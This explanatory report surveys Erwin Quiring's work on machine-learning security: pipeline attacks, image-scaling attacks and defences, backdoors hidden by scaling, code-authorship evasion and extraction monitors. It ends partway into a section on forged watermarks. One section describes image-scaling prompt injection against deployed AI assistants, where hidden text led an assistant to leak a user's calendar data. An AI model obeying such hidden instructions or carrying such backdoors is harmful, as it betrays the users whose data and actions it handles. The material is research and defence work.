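# Erwin Quiring on the security of machine learning: pipelines, realistic attackers and sound evaluation

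## Quiring's argument and the parts of a machine-learning system

Erwin Quiring is a computer-security researcher in Germany who studies how people can attack machine-learning systems, which derive their rules from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such systems filter spam, flag malicious software, and recognise faces and road signs, and somebody may gain from making them fail at any of these tasks. Most research on these attacks has concentrated on the trained model. Quiring largely studies what surrounds the model, namely the input files and pictures, the steps that turn them into numbers, and the experiments researchers use to decide that a system is safe.

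Quiring studied in Münster and took his doctorate at TU Braunschweig in October 2021 under Konrad Rieck, with the thesis *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space* (2021). He then became a postdoctoral researcher in the CASA research cluster at Ruhr University Bochum. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) also lists him at ICSI, an institute in Berkeley. By February 2026 he was no longer listed at Bochum. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, gives his affiliation as _fbeta.

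Three claims recur in this work. An attacker can attack every stage of a learning system, not only the model. Calling a system robust means little until someone has specified a realistic attacker and tested the system against it. Security research that uses machine learning often reports better results than its methods support.

In the abstract for *On the Security of Machine Learning*, a 2022 talk at King's College London, Quiring wrote, "But can we trust machine learning?" and answered, "Unfortunately, the answer is No." His reason was that learning methods are open to several types of attack, which hinder their secure use for jobs such as malware detection or autonomous driving. This reason is narrower than his answer, because it concerns systems with an adversary. It doesn't imply that learning methods perform badly on ordinary inputs, or that every vulnerable system will meet a capable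 attacker.

### From an object to a label

The thesis is about classification, the task of assigning an object to one of several classes. The object, z, might be a PDF file, a photograph or the source code of a program, and Quiring calls the set of all such objects the problem space, Z. The system assigns z a label, such as "malicious" or "benign", in three steps.

Preprocessing, written ρ (rho), turns the object into a more convenient object of the same kind, so the result is still in the problem space. The image recognisers VGG19 and Inception-v3 accept only pictures of 224 × 224 and 299 × 299 pixels respectively, so software has to resize almost every photograph first. With source code, preprocessing can mean expanding macros, which are abbreviations that programmers define.

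Feature extraction, written φ (phi), turns the preprocessed object into a list of d numbers, a vector in what Quiring calls the feature space, F. After this step, the system works only with those numbers.

Classification, written f, turns the vector into a label. A learning algorithm has already set the model's internal parameters, using examples with known labels. Given a new vector, the model computes a score for every class, and f returns the class with the highest score. The whole system is therefore

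c(z) = f(φ(ρ(z))),

which reads from the inside out: preprocess, extract features, classify.

Quiring's example of φ comes from authorship attribution, the task of working out which programmer wrote a piece of code. The simplest method counts words. He counts five in a seven-line C function named foo, which calls itself to compute a factorial: "foo" occurs twice, "return" twice, "typedef" never, "int" three times and "long" never, which gives the vector (2, 2, 0, 3, 0). A real system works on the same principle but counts many more words, and other things too.

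Nobody can reverse this step. Changing "a - 1" to "1 - a" in the function stops it from computing factorials but leaves every word count the same, so one vector can represent several different programs. Other vectors correspond to no valid program. Quiring mentions one that would require more opening brackets than closing ones, which breaks the syntax of the language. An attacker may therefore calculate a perfect vector for fooling the model but have no program that produces it. This difficulty gives rise to what Quiring calls problem-space attacks, in which the attacker has to deliver a working object.

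Digital images are the exception because their features can simply be the pixel values. φ then changes nothing, and anyone who has computed a misleading vector can save it as a picture. Attack research has favoured images, and Quiring complains that its results don't carry over directly to PDF files or code. But images also pass through ρ, the step just before φ, where they are resized, and that step is open to attack.

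The three-step formula describes the kind of classifier that was standard in 2021. For large language models, Evertz and colleagues draw a longer pipeline, from data collection through pre-training, fine-tuning and prompt engineering to evaluation. The formula does not cover everything in this pipeline, but the practice of asking what can go wrong at each stage still applies.

### Six types of attack

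Quiring places six types of attack along the pipeline.

- Adversarial preprocessing targets the steps before the model: the attacker alters an input so that those steps turn it into something else, as when a photograph shows a different picture once software has shrunk it (an image-scaling attack).
- Poisoning targets training: the attacker tampers with the training data or the model so that the system misbehaves later.
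- Adversarial examples target the finished classifier: the attacker alters an input so that the model assigns it to the wrong class.
- Model extraction targets the model's parameters: the attacker sends in many inputs and reconstructs the model from the answers.
- Hyperparameter extraction targets the settings that developers fix before training, such as the number of layers in a neural network, and the attacker again infers them from answers.
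- Membership inference targets the privacy of the training data: the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in it.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that is harder to notice. For example, an attacker with access to the training pictures for a road-sign recogniser can add a small symbol to a few pictures of one class, so that the learning algorithm associates the symbol with that class. The trained system recognises signs correctly, and would pass an ordinary test, until somebody puts the symbol on a sign. In plainer poisoning, the attacker shifts the boundary between the classes during training, so that the system classifies a malware sample as harmless without any change to the sample.

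The thesis gives two mathematical formulations of adversarial examples. In both, the attacker starts from a vector x and looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) is the class she wants. In the first, she makes δ as small as possible, so that x + δ falls just across the boundary between two classes. In the second, she limits the size of δ and maximizes the model's confidence in the wrong class within that limit. The first shows how sensitive a classifier is. The second is more useful in an attack because it still works if the boundary moves a little, and it is more likely to fool another model that the attacker has never examined.

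Linear models are the simplest example of how much an attacker can learn from a model's answers. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant: g(x) = w·x + b. With d features, it has d + 1 unknown numbers. Each answer that includes the exact score gives the attacker one equation, so d + 1 suitably chosen queries recover the model completely. For a linear model on the five word counts above, six queries are enough. If the attacker has to submit real programs instead of vectors, she needs six programs whose counts yield independent equations. Quiring reports that research has found little effect from the obvious remedy of returning only the label and withholding the scores.

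He looked for better remedies in an older field, digital watermarking. A watermark is a hidden mark in an image or recording, and a detector decides whether the mark is there. Quiring observed that the detector, like a classifier, divides a space of vectors with a boundary, and that attackers in both fields probe this boundary with repeated queries. If so, defences should transfer between the fields. In one case study, a machine-learning defence that detects inputs unlike any legitimate data stopped an attack that removes watermarks. In the other, he took a watermarking defence that detects runs of queries close to the boundary and used it to protect a decision tree, a model made of successive yes-or-no questions, against extraction. He also tested an attacker who hid her queries among harmless ones. When she knew a tenth of the training data and sent 40 harmless queries for each real one,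 she still could not recover the whole tree. With a larger share of the data she could, so the defence depends on how well the owner has guarded the training set.

Membership inference exploits a similar leak. Models tend to behave differently on records they were trained on, mainly because of overfitting, which means fitting the training examples too closely. In one attack Quiring describes, the attacker queries the model with random objects that are almost certainly not in the training data, notes the model's confidence, and treats any record that gets higher confidence as a probable member. If the data came from a medical study, the attack can reveal that a certain person took part.

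This part of the thesis is a survey, mostly of attacks that other people discovered. It shows that researchers have found at least one attack on each component, but it can't show that the components are equally at risk, because the attacks have such different requirements. Poisoning requires access to the training data or the model, extraction requires only the ability to send queries, and attacking image scaling requires knowing the scaling method and the target size.

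### Threat models

Before making any claim about safety, security researchers set out these demands in a threat model, a description of the attacker. Quiring divides this description in the usual way, into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

An attacker may want to control the system's answers while it keeps working normally (an attack on integrity), make it useless to legitimate users (availability), or obtain private information about the model or the data (confidentiality). An attack on the answers is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do. Targeted attacks are harder, so a programmer who wants to stay anonymous has an easier task than one who wants to frame a colleague.

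An attacker may know the training data, the features (including the preprocessing), the kind of learning algorithm, and the parameters of the trained model. A white-box attacker knows all four. A gray-box attacker knows some of them, typically the features and the kind of algorithm. She can collect similar data, train a substitute model, and develop an attack on it that often also works on the original. A black-box attacker knows none of the four and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

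Quiring adds that even a black-box attacker can usually make a good guess at the features and the data, which matters for anyone who relies on secrecy. Published papers describe which features malware detectors use, Android malware collections draw on the same app markets, and the common image libraries offer a limited number of scaling methods, which an attacker can try out.

Capability covers what the attacker can reach and what she can change without spoiling her attack. An attacker who faces a finished system may control only her input. Malware must still work after she disguises it, and the pixels of an ordinary 8-bit image must stay between 0 and 255.

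When a researcher tests a defence, it also matters whether the attacker adapts to it. A non-adaptive attacker uses existing attacks unchanged, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to get around it. In his experiments on image scaling, Quiring gives the adaptive attacker full knowledge of the defence. The distinction matters for adversarial training, where the defender generates adversarial examples, labels them correctly and adds them to the training data. Quiring notes that the resulting model resists only the attack methods used to generate those examples, and that an attacker with another method can succeed again. He judged in 2021 that such counter-attacks had defeated most defences against adversarial examples.

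A more realistic evaluation can therefore make a system look either more or less secure. An attacker who must produce a working file is weaker than she appears in a feature-space calculation, while one who knows the defence is stronger than she appears in a test with old attacks. Readers cannot tell which of these errors, if any, a robustness figure contains unless it comes with a threat model.

### How far the view is Quiring's own

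Quiring is the sole author of the thesis, so it is the best evidence for what he himself thinks. In it, he states that machine learning can be attacked at all stages of the pipeline and insists on attackers who must produce real objects. However, he based the thesis on three co-authored papers, from 2018, 2019 and 2020, and added unpublished material. He is the first author of all three papers, and Rieck is a co-author of each.

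Quiring shares much more of the credit for the claim about over-optimistic research. Its main source is *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), a study of common flaws in published work. Daniel Arp is the first of its eight authors. Evertz and colleagues extended the idea to language models in a paper with fifteen authors, where Quiring is listed twelfth and two others share the lead. Quiring had accepted the point by the time of his thesis, where he warns that a malware detector that catches 99% of malware and raises false alarms on only 1% of harmless files sounds excellent, but raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones if harmless files outnumber malware a hundred to one.

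Quiring's colleague Thorsten Eisenhofer, who co-wrote *Chasing Shadows*, holds a related view. In *Our New Faculty Dr. Thorsten Eisenhofer Introduces Himself* (Theobald, 2026), he says that security research often examines models in isolation, although they are part of larger systems, and that attackers in practice rarely target the model directly. This last point fits Quiring's interest in what surrounds the model, but it is also a reason to be careful with the "No" of the London talk, since an attack that works in an experiment may not be the one a criminal would choose.

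This report reconstructs "Quiring's view" from the thesis and the talk, which support it firmly, and from papers that others led, which are weaker evidence for it. The view concerns security, meaning deliberate attacks and the quality of the research on them, and gives no grounds for attributing to him a position on AI alignment or governance.

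## Attacks on preprocessing and feature extraction

In 2019 Xiao and colleagues introduced the image-scaling attack, which exploits the resizing that almost every photograph goes through before it reaches a classifier. In an example from Quiring's thesis, an image of a "do not enter" sign becomes an image of a "no parking" sign when software shrinks it, and a self-driving car that relied on the result might drive into oncoming traffic.

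### The attacker's two aims

The attacker starts with a source image S, which people will see, and a target image T, which she wants the model to receive. She then looks for a change Δ to the source that meets two aims: the shrunken version of S + Δ must match T, and S + Δ at full size must still look like S. If she didn't care about the disguise, she could simply paste an enlarged copy of T over S. Together the two aims make an optimisation problem:

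minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε.

The attacker wants the smallest overall change to the picture for which no pixel of the shrunken version differs from the target by more than a small amount ε. Common image libraries resize horizontally and then vertically, and each step amounts to multiplying the picture by a fixed matrix. This makes the problem easy to solve with standard software, one column of pixels at a time.

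The formula uses only the scaling method and the size of the output, both of which the attacker can work out by sending test images. It does not use the model or its training data. Caffe, PyTorch and TensorFlow all used the same type of scaling algorithm by default when Quiring examined them. Making the model more robust would not help, because it receives a genuine picture of a "no parking" sign and labels it correctly.

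### Why a few pixels are enough

In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues explained why such a small change can replace the whole picture. A scaling algorithm moves a window across the source in regular steps and computes each output pixel as a weighted average of the pixels under the window. The step length is the scaling ratio β, the old width divided by the new. If the window's width σ is smaller than the step, the algorithm skips the pixels in between. For a square picture, it reads at most σ²/β² of the pixels.

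When software shrinks an image from 1,792 × 1,792 pixels to 224 × 224, a factor of 8 per side, each output pixel stands for a block of 64 source pixels.

| Scaling method | Window | Source pixels read |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 × 1 | 1 in 64 (about 1.6%) |
| Bilinear, in OpenCV | 2 × 2 | 4 in 64 (6.25%) |
| Bicubic, in OpenCV | 4 × 4 | 16 in 64 (25%) |
| Area | 8 × 8 | all |
| Bilinear, in Pillow | 16 × 16 | all, with overlapping windows |

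With nearest-neighbour scaling, an attacker who sets 50,176 of the source image's 3.2 million pixels controls the entire output. The changed pixels are spread evenly among unchanged ones, so people don't notice them. A larger source image makes the attack easier, because the share of pixels that affect the output falls with the square of the scaling ratio.

The underlying effect is called aliasing. If a signal is sampled less than twice as often as its fastest oscillation, different signals can produce the same samples. The attacker creates a picture that contains a second picture in exactly the pixels that the algorithm samples.

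Some software is easier to attack because it uses fewer pixels than its nominal window covers. At any whole-number ratio, the version of TensorFlow that Quiring examined centres the window exactly on one pixel and gives the neighbours a weight of zero. Its bilinear and bicubic methods therefore also read only 1 pixel in 64 in this example. OpenCV does the same at odd ratios such as 3 or 5. An attacker who can choose the size of her picture can choose the ratio that suits her best.

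### Two defences

The direct remedy is to read every pixel. Ideally, the scaling algorithm widens its window as the scaling ratio grows and weights all pixels in the window equally, as area scaling does by averaging each block. Pillow, the image library that PyTorch uses, widens the window for all its methods except nearest-neighbour, though most of them weight pixels unequally. Reading every pixel makes scaling slower and sometimes blurs the picture.

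Quiring and colleagues designed a filter for developers who have to keep a vulnerable algorithm. The filter runs before the algorithm, identifies the pixels it will read, and replaces each with either the median of the surrounding pixels or a random neighbour. At a ratio of 8, the median comes from a window of 16 × 16 pixels, and an attacker has to alter about half of them to control the median.

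They tested the defences on photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, using the model VGG19 and 600 source pictures with ratios from 2 to 10. Ordinary attacks almost always delivered the target picture; the lowest success rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear method. To judge the disguise, they asked 36 people what they saw in a sample of the attack images. At ratios above 5, participants missed most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow, but they spotted the hidden picture every time with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

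The researchers then tested the defence against an attacker who knew it. Against Pillow, she concentrated her changes on two pixels per window. In 120 attempts for each method, she never succeeded against bilinear scaling and succeeded once against bicubic, with obvious traces of the target in the picture. Against area scaling she could always produce the target, but only by largely overwriting the source. The similarity between source and attack image averaged 8.6 decibels with one strategy and 6.7 with another. Values above 25 indicate a close match, and the researchers counted anything below 15 as a failure. When the attacker could pick the source that best suited her target, the better average rose to 16. That is just above the failure threshold, so this case has to be judged by the pictures themselves, and the target was visible in all of them.

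The filters stopped every ordinary attack. With the median filter, the model also recovered the original label for at least 99.6% of attack images and kept its usual label for about 99% of clean ones. With the random filter, both figures were between 88% and 98%. An attacker who knew about the median filter began to succeed only when allowed to change more than 40% of the pixels in each window, and changing 20% already left clear marks. People noticed the manipulation in the vast majority of cases, and in the rest the picture was too distorted for them to make out the target.

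Quiring calls this a "rare success" for defences and attributes it to the simplicity of scaling. A scaling algorithm is a short, fixed formula, so an analyst can list the pixels that matter and protect them. Nobody can do this for a neural network, because its behaviour depends on a huge number of learned parameters. The experiments support his explanation, since which methods resisted attack could be predicted from the window sizes in the source code.

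Kim, Abuadbba and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, objected that these defences are incompatible with existing scaling algorithms and can degrade the image. The objection about quality applies much more to the random filter, which changed the label of up to one clean image in nine, than to the median filter. The objection about compatibility is fair when the defence replaces the scaling algorithm, because a model may need retraining on the new output. It is less convincing for the filters, which run before the existing algorithm.

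### Hidden backdoors and how to detect them

Preventing an attack does not reveal that somebody attempted one, and this matters most for training data. The trigger of an ordinary backdoor, such as a black square in the corner of a training picture, is visible to anyone who checks the data. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) used scaling to hide the trigger. The square appears only after the software has shrunk the picture, so the model learns from it, but a person looking at the full-size file is likely to miss it.

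They enlarged the very small images in CIFAR-10 to 256 × 256 pixels and used TensorFlow to shrink them back to 32 × 32. With 5% of the training data altered, the backdoor worked almost perfectly, and hiding the trigger did not lower its success rate. Two existing detectors missed the manipulation. Both shrink a picture, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original, but the trigger, a small square, changes too little of the picture to stand out. The test favored the attacker, though, because at this scaling ratio of 8 TensorFlow reads only one pixel in 64.

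In 2023 Quiring and colleagues developed two better kinds of detector. The first looks for peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum. The attacker has to place her changes at fixed intervals, which produces peaks at positions the defender can calculate. The second kind cleans the picture with the median or random filter and measures how much has changed. When the attacker had replaced the whole picture, the best frequency method classified every test image correctly, and the best cleaning method classified 99.8% of them correctly. An earlier frequency method from Kim and colleagues, which counts peaks anywhere in the spectrum, did no better than guessing.

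Small hidden triggers were harder to detect. The best frequency method was 89.8% accurate, and two methods that clean and compare the picture patch by patch were about 76% accurate. These figures overstate how many attacks were caught, because half of the test images were clean and a detector that never raises an alarm would score 50%. With false-alarm rates of 1% to 2%, they imply that the frequency method caught about 81% of the attacks and the patch methods only a little more than half. The paper's introduction says the patch methods detect at least three out of four attacks, which mistakes accuracy for the share of attacks caught.

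When the attacker knew about the detectors, the results reversed, with the frequency methods failing and the spatial ones still working. Quiring and colleagues recommend using both kinds. An attacker who knows how to evade the frequency test therefore still has a good chance of hiding a small trigger in a training set, unless the defender also uses a robust scaling algorithm, which would keep the trigger from reaching the model intact.

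### Combining scaling with adversarial examples

The 2020 paper claimed a defence against "all possible attack variants", but Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) found one that it did not cover in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*. Their attacker hides an adversarial example made from the same picture, rather than a different picture. She puts the misleading change into the pixels that the scaling algorithm reads, so it has its full effect on the model but takes up little of the large picture.

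They let the attacker see only the labels the model returned. The ImageNet pictures were 672 × 672 pixels, and OpenCV shrank them to 224 × 224. With 10,000 queries per picture, a standard attack on the model alone succeeded 33% of the time within a fixed limit on the size of the change, adjusted for resolution. Exploiting the scaling step raised this to 74%. With the median filter in place, the rate was still 39%, rising to 67% after 20,000 queries, compared with 53% for the attack on the model alone. Three detectors from Kim and colleagues also failed to remove the advantage.

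The median filter fails here because an adversarial example requires only a small shift in the median, which the attacker can usually achieve by slightly changing pixels with values close to it. To replace a dog with a cat, she would have to move the median of each window much further, which means overwriting many pixels.

The random filter withstood the attack. Gao and colleagues explain that, averaged over its random choices, it gives every pixel in the window the same weight, as area scaling does, so an attacker cannot hide a change by altering only a few pixels. This reverses Quiring's ranking of the filters, since he had recommended the random one mainly where speed mattered more than picture quality. Gao and colleagues advise developers to avoid add-on filters and use a scaling algorithm that is robust by design.

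Quiring had discussed the same combination in his thesis. He conceded that it gets past his defences, because source and target show essentially the same content. But he considered it a lesser threat because the attacker also has to fool the model, and so loses the independence from the model that made scaling attacks so worrying. He was right about that loss, but the extra work need not cost much. When Gao and colleagues attacked Tencent's commercial image-recognition service, 3,000 queries cost $1.18 per picture, and exploiting the scaling step raised the success rate from 22% to 52%.

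So the claim of complete prevention is too strong unless "attack" means replacing the picture with an unrelated one. The explanation of the root cause holds up better. Gao and colleagues themselves use it to work out which defences can work, and their advice to weight all pixels equally is the first of Quiring's two remedies.

### Image scaling in deployed products

All these experiments targeted classifiers. Many newer models accept pictures of varying size, but the software around them often still shrinks large uploads, which can leave them open to image-scaling attacks. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes successful attacks on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and command-line tool and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, an AI product from another company.

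Here the hidden content was text. When a user uploads a harmless-looking picture and the software shrinks it, written instructions appear that the model may follow as if the user had given them. This is known as prompt injection. In one demonstration, the assistant sent data from the user's calendar to an outsider. The leak also required a configuration that let the assistant use connected services without asking for confirmation.

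The company refers its readers to Quiring and colleagues for the theory but disagrees about the remedy. It considers searching for the least vulnerable algorithm unreliable and would rather developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If developers must shrink an image, the company recommends showing users the version that the model receives. Its strongest recommendation is that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit consent.

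Trail of Bits built attacks for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, so its results do not show that area scaling fails. Quiring's tests do not show whether it stops prompt injections, because they measured whether a classifier recognised the target and whether people noticed it. A prompt injection needs only a few legible words, and an attacker may be able to produce those with less control over the output. Either way, asking for confirmation is the safer choice for an assistant that can send emails, because it also helps against instructions that arrive by another route.

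### Beyond image scaling

Quiring and colleagues were optimistic that a thorough analysis of the cause would make it possible to prevent attacks on other kinds of preprocessing too. The abstract of *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a Black Hat Europe talk with the same title as the company's report, lists audio transformations and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots, as other ways to insert hidden instructions.

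Quiring's second example is stemming, which reduces words to a common stem before a program analyses a text. "Attacker" and "attacking" both become "attack". Suppose someone has to lower a text classifier's count of "attack" by one to mislead it. In the sentence "The attacker is attacking", she can change "attacker" to "intruder" or "attacking" to "targeting", whichever reads more naturally. Quiring admits that this is a much smaller weakness than the one in scaling. Stemming gives the attacker more options but doesn't let her replace the text that the model receives.

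A defender can also use the steps before classification. Every camera leaves a faint, distinctive noise pattern in its pictures, which investigators use to link photographs to devices. An attacker can estimate the pattern from published photographs and add it to her own. In earlier work that Quiring describes in the thesis, he and his co-authors proposed that owners publish only compressed pictures and keep the originals private. Compression destroys part of the pattern, so a check that extracts only this part relies on information the attacker cannot recover from the published files.

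Detectors for AI-generated pictures rely on evidence that the attacker controls. *Misleading Deep-Fake Detection with GAN Fingerprints* (Wesselkamp, Rieck and colleagues, 2022), which Quiring co-wrote, studied detectors that look for traces left in a picture's frequency spectrum by generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator. The researchers removed these traces directly from finished pictures, without querying the detector or changing the generator, and the pictures often escaped detection. Scaling defences work because the attacker leaves most of the original pixels in place for the defender to use, but someone who publishes a fake picture can remove the traces because people can't see them.

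## What a realistic attacker can do

An attacker who has calculated a misleading feature vector still needs a working file whose features match it, or come close enough. Researchers often skipped this step. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues noted in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) that of more than 1,600 papers on attacking machine learning from the previous six years, only about 40 dealt with malware, and many of those altered only feature vectors.

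### One edit, seventeen features

Quiring illustrates the difficulty with a six-line C program that prints the numbers from 0 to 9 in a loop. The programmer declared the counter, t, inside the loop's header. Suppose this habit helps identify the programmer. An attribution system can count how often a declaration sits directly under a loop in the program's syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts nest. The attacker wants to lower this count from one to zero.

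She can't delete the declaration, because the program would no longer compile. This is the first of the thesis's four dilemmas, that the rules of the problem space limit what an attacker can change. She can, however, move the declaration to its own line above the loop. The program still does the same thing, but 17 of its 289 features have changed. For example, the name t now occurs five times in the tree instead of four, and the average depth of "int" has dropped from 4.5 to 4. Such side effects are the second dilemma. The count would be higher with a weighting step that many attribution systems use, which spreads each change over further features.

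The third dilemma is that the same edit would change different features around another loop with different code next to it, so the attacker can't work out its effect once and rely on it afterwards. The fourth is that she can't start from the feature vector she wants and calculate a matching program.

Her way out is to edit the real object and use the classifier's answers as a guide. Quiring writes this as an optimisation problem:

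minimise |T| subject to c(T(z)) = y* and T(z) ⊨ Γ.

Here T is a sequence of edits to the object z, |T| is the number of edits, and y* is the label the attacker wants. Γ (gamma) stands for the constraints the edited object must satisfy. As with feature vectors, the attacker can instead maximise the classifier's confidence in y*.

### Five constraints

Three of the constraints in Γ are mandatory. The object must behave as before. It must also look plausible to anyone who might inspect it, which rules out framing a colleague by pasting in her code wholesale. Finally, the attacker can make only the edits that the type of object allows. For example, misspelling a keyword breaks a program, though a misspelt word may pass in an email.

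Quiring recommends two more constraints for a strong attack. It should survive a change in preprocessing. An attack that only changes tabs and spaces doesn't, because the defender can run a tool that formats all code alike. It should also avoid relying on a semantic gap, a difference between what the learning system reads in a file and what the program using the file reads. For example, PDF viewers skip anything placed between the reference table and the trailer at the end of a file, but some classifiers extract features from it. An attacker can fill that space with harmless-looking content and leave the malicious part unchanged.

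Part of this framework comes from Pierazzi and colleagues. They credit Quiring's 2019 paper on source code with describing the dilemma in both directions, but they generalised the problem to other kinds of object, set out four of the five constraints together for the first time, and formalised the side effects. Quiring's thesis adds the fifth constraint, on semantic gaps. Lorenzo Cavallaro, one of Pierazzi's co-authors, examined the thesis.

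Pierazzi and colleagues showed that an attacker can also satisfy such constraints outside source code. They transplanted pieces of harmless Android apps into malicious ones, and the modified apps evaded a well-known malware detector and a hardened version of it. Producing a disguised app took a few minutes on average.

### Imitating a programmer

The main experiment in this part of the thesis comes from *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019). Quiring, Maier and Rieck attacked two systems that identify who wrote a C++ program. The programs came from 204 contestants in Google's 2017 Code Jam competition who had all solved the same eight problems. The systems learned from the solutions to seven problems, then named the author of each solution to the eighth. One used a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, and drew on both words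 and syntax. The other was a neural network that used only words. Before the attack, the first was right 90% of the time and the second 88%.

The attacker had only black-box access, though she could see the score for each author. She could make 35 types of edit, such as turning one kind of loop into another, renaming variables, moving a block of code into a new function, or replacing a C++ output command with its C equivalent.

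A single edit often leaves the scores unchanged, so a search that accepts only immediate improvements can get stuck. The researchers used Monte-Carlo tree search, a method known from the Go program AlphaGo. It tries random sequences of up to five edits, records the resulting scores, makes the first edit of the most promising branch, and starts again from there.

When the attacker only wanted to hide the author, she succeeded 99% of the time, and the systems' accuracy fell to 1%. In most cases she added, removed or changed fewer than five lines, in files that averaged 74 lines. Against the random forest, these changes usually altered about half of the features.

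To test whether an attacker could frame another programmer, the researchers picked 20 programmers and tried to pass off each one's code as the work of each of the others. When the attacker had two other files by the target to copy habits from, 77% of attempts succeeded against the random forest and 81% against the neural network. Without these files, 71% and 69% succeeded. Quiring concludes that more than three out of four programmers can be impersonated, but the percentages are shares of attempts, not of programmers, and some programmers were much easier to imitate than others. With the random forest, most of the 20 were easy for nearly everyone to imitate, while most attempts to imitate two of them failed.

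In a harder version, the attacker never saw the random forest's scores and had to practise on a substitute model she had trained on other code by the same people. She still succeeded 52% of the time.

Every altered program gave the right output on the contest's test input, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the edits preserved the programs' behaviour. One edit, for example, replaces a text string of any length with a fixed-size array, which could fail on longer input.

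The evidence for plausibility is weaker. Fifteen people, from undergraduates to professional computer scientists, each received three unaltered programs for reference and six others, and were told that three of the six had been altered. They classified 60% correctly, while guessing would give 50%. With only 90 judgements, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%. All nine programs also came from different authors, whereas an investigator in a real dispute would compare the suspicious file with other code by the same person and might notice more.

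### Easier ways in

These attacks did not change layout or comments or add junk code, because a defender could easily neutralise such tricks. But Quiring also expects attackers to exploit simpler weak spots first. If he is right, defenders are more likely to face simpler attacks than the most impressive one in the thesis.

Microsoft's 2020 competition gives some idea of what attackers do when they can choose their own methods. Teams first built Windows malware detectors that had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware samples, raise false alarms on at most 1% of harmless files, and return a result within five seconds. Five attackers then tried to get 50 pieces of malware past the detectors. They could alter the files in any way that kept the malware working, and they saw only whether a detector labeled a file "malicious" or "benign".

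In *Against All Odds* (2020), Quiring, Pirch and colleagues describe their winning detector, PEberus. It combines several models with a record of malicious files it has already encountered, and rejects a file if any component flags it. In one of the models, added content can raise the malware score but never lower it. PEberus also runs simple checks for semantic gaps, such as data in the padding between sections of a file, where harmless programs have only zeros.

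The organisers counted the attack files that still worked and had fooled at least one detector. PEberus missed 23% of these, compared with 58% for the runner-up and 94% for a baseline model. Results varied widely between attackers. Those who padded malware with content from harmless programs never beat PEberus, and signing the files with home-made certificates worked for 18% of them. One team got all 50 samples through by encrypting the malware and packing it into a program that unpacks it when run. This worked because PEberus examines files without running them.

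The encryption trick can be used without knowing any learning theory. One could call it a semantic gap, since the detector reads scrambled bytes while Windows runs the program inside them. Quiring and colleagues observe that most contestants seemed to rely on expertise in malware rather than on attacking the model. The prediction about simple weak spots therefore held up, though in a small contest with five attackers.

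Quiring makes the constraint on semantic gaps optional, which allows for two kinds of test. Someone preparing a detector for next month's attacks should test it with simple tricks. The constraint is still useful once those tricks have been blocked, because only an attack that avoids them can show which weaknesses remain.

Attacks on other applications have also come to require less effort. In *No more Reviewer #2* (2023), Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues used adversarial learning to manipulate the software that assigns conference papers to reviewers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that when AI systems write the reviews, rewriting a paper once with a language model is enough to raise its scores, without optimisation or hidden instructions.

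### How much a defence depends on the attacker

In his thesis, Quiring borrows a query monitor from digital watermarking to stop people from copying a decision tree. It is a good example of how much a defence's results can change with the assumptions about the attacker.

The copying attack works on a service that returns a confidence score with each answer, which lets the attacker distinguish the tree's end points, or leaves. She varies one feature at a time and repeatedly halves the search interval until she finds the value at which the answer changes. Many of her queries therefore lie very close to the boundaries between leaves. The monitor draws a margin around each boundary and computes the ratio of queries inside the margins to queries outside. It raises the alarm when this ratio, averaged over the leaves, exceeds 0.3. In the tests, the ratio for honest users never exceeded 0.2.

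Quiring tried this on five trees. Without the monitor, the attacker copied all five completely, using between 108 and 9,615 queries. The table shows the share of leaves she obtained before the monitor blocked her. In the later columns, she hides each real query among "cover" queries, which are either random or based on training data she has acquired.

| Dataset | Leaves (average) | No cover queries | 40 random cover queries | 5 cover queries, half the data known | 40 cover queries, half the data known |
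|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 9% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Carseats | 13.2 | 20% | 46% | 89% | 100% |
| College | 18.8 | 10% | 8% | 32% | 100% |
| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 20% | 48% | 99% | 100% |
| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 11% | 11% | 100% | 100% |

The defence looks excellent against an attacker who knows nothing about the monitor. Random cover queries help her only on some trees, because she has to keep the ratio low in almost every leaf and doesn't know where the leaves are. Quiring writes that she still can't extract the whole tree, which is true of four trees but not of Iris, the smallest. Cover also adds many queries. On the Orange Juice tree, random cover raised the number from 4,804 to more than 86,000 and still yielded only half of the leaves. Once she knows half of the training data, she can aim her cover queries, and the defence fails.

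The thesis also carries a defence over in the opposite direction, from machine learning to watermarking. An existing attack had removed the watermark from all 50 test pictures. With suitable settings, the defence reduced this to none and raised no false alarms. The attack was used unchanged, so the result is comparable only to the column without cover queries.

### Forged watermarks

Later work on watermarks shows that a realistic attacker can also be more dangerous than the defender assumed. Several companies mark the pictures their AI models generate so that they can recognise them later. In a semantic watermark, the mark is a pattern in the random noise the model starts from. To check a picture, the company runs the generation process backwards and looks for the pattern in the noise it recovers. Defenders assumed this was safe as long as the company kept its model secret.

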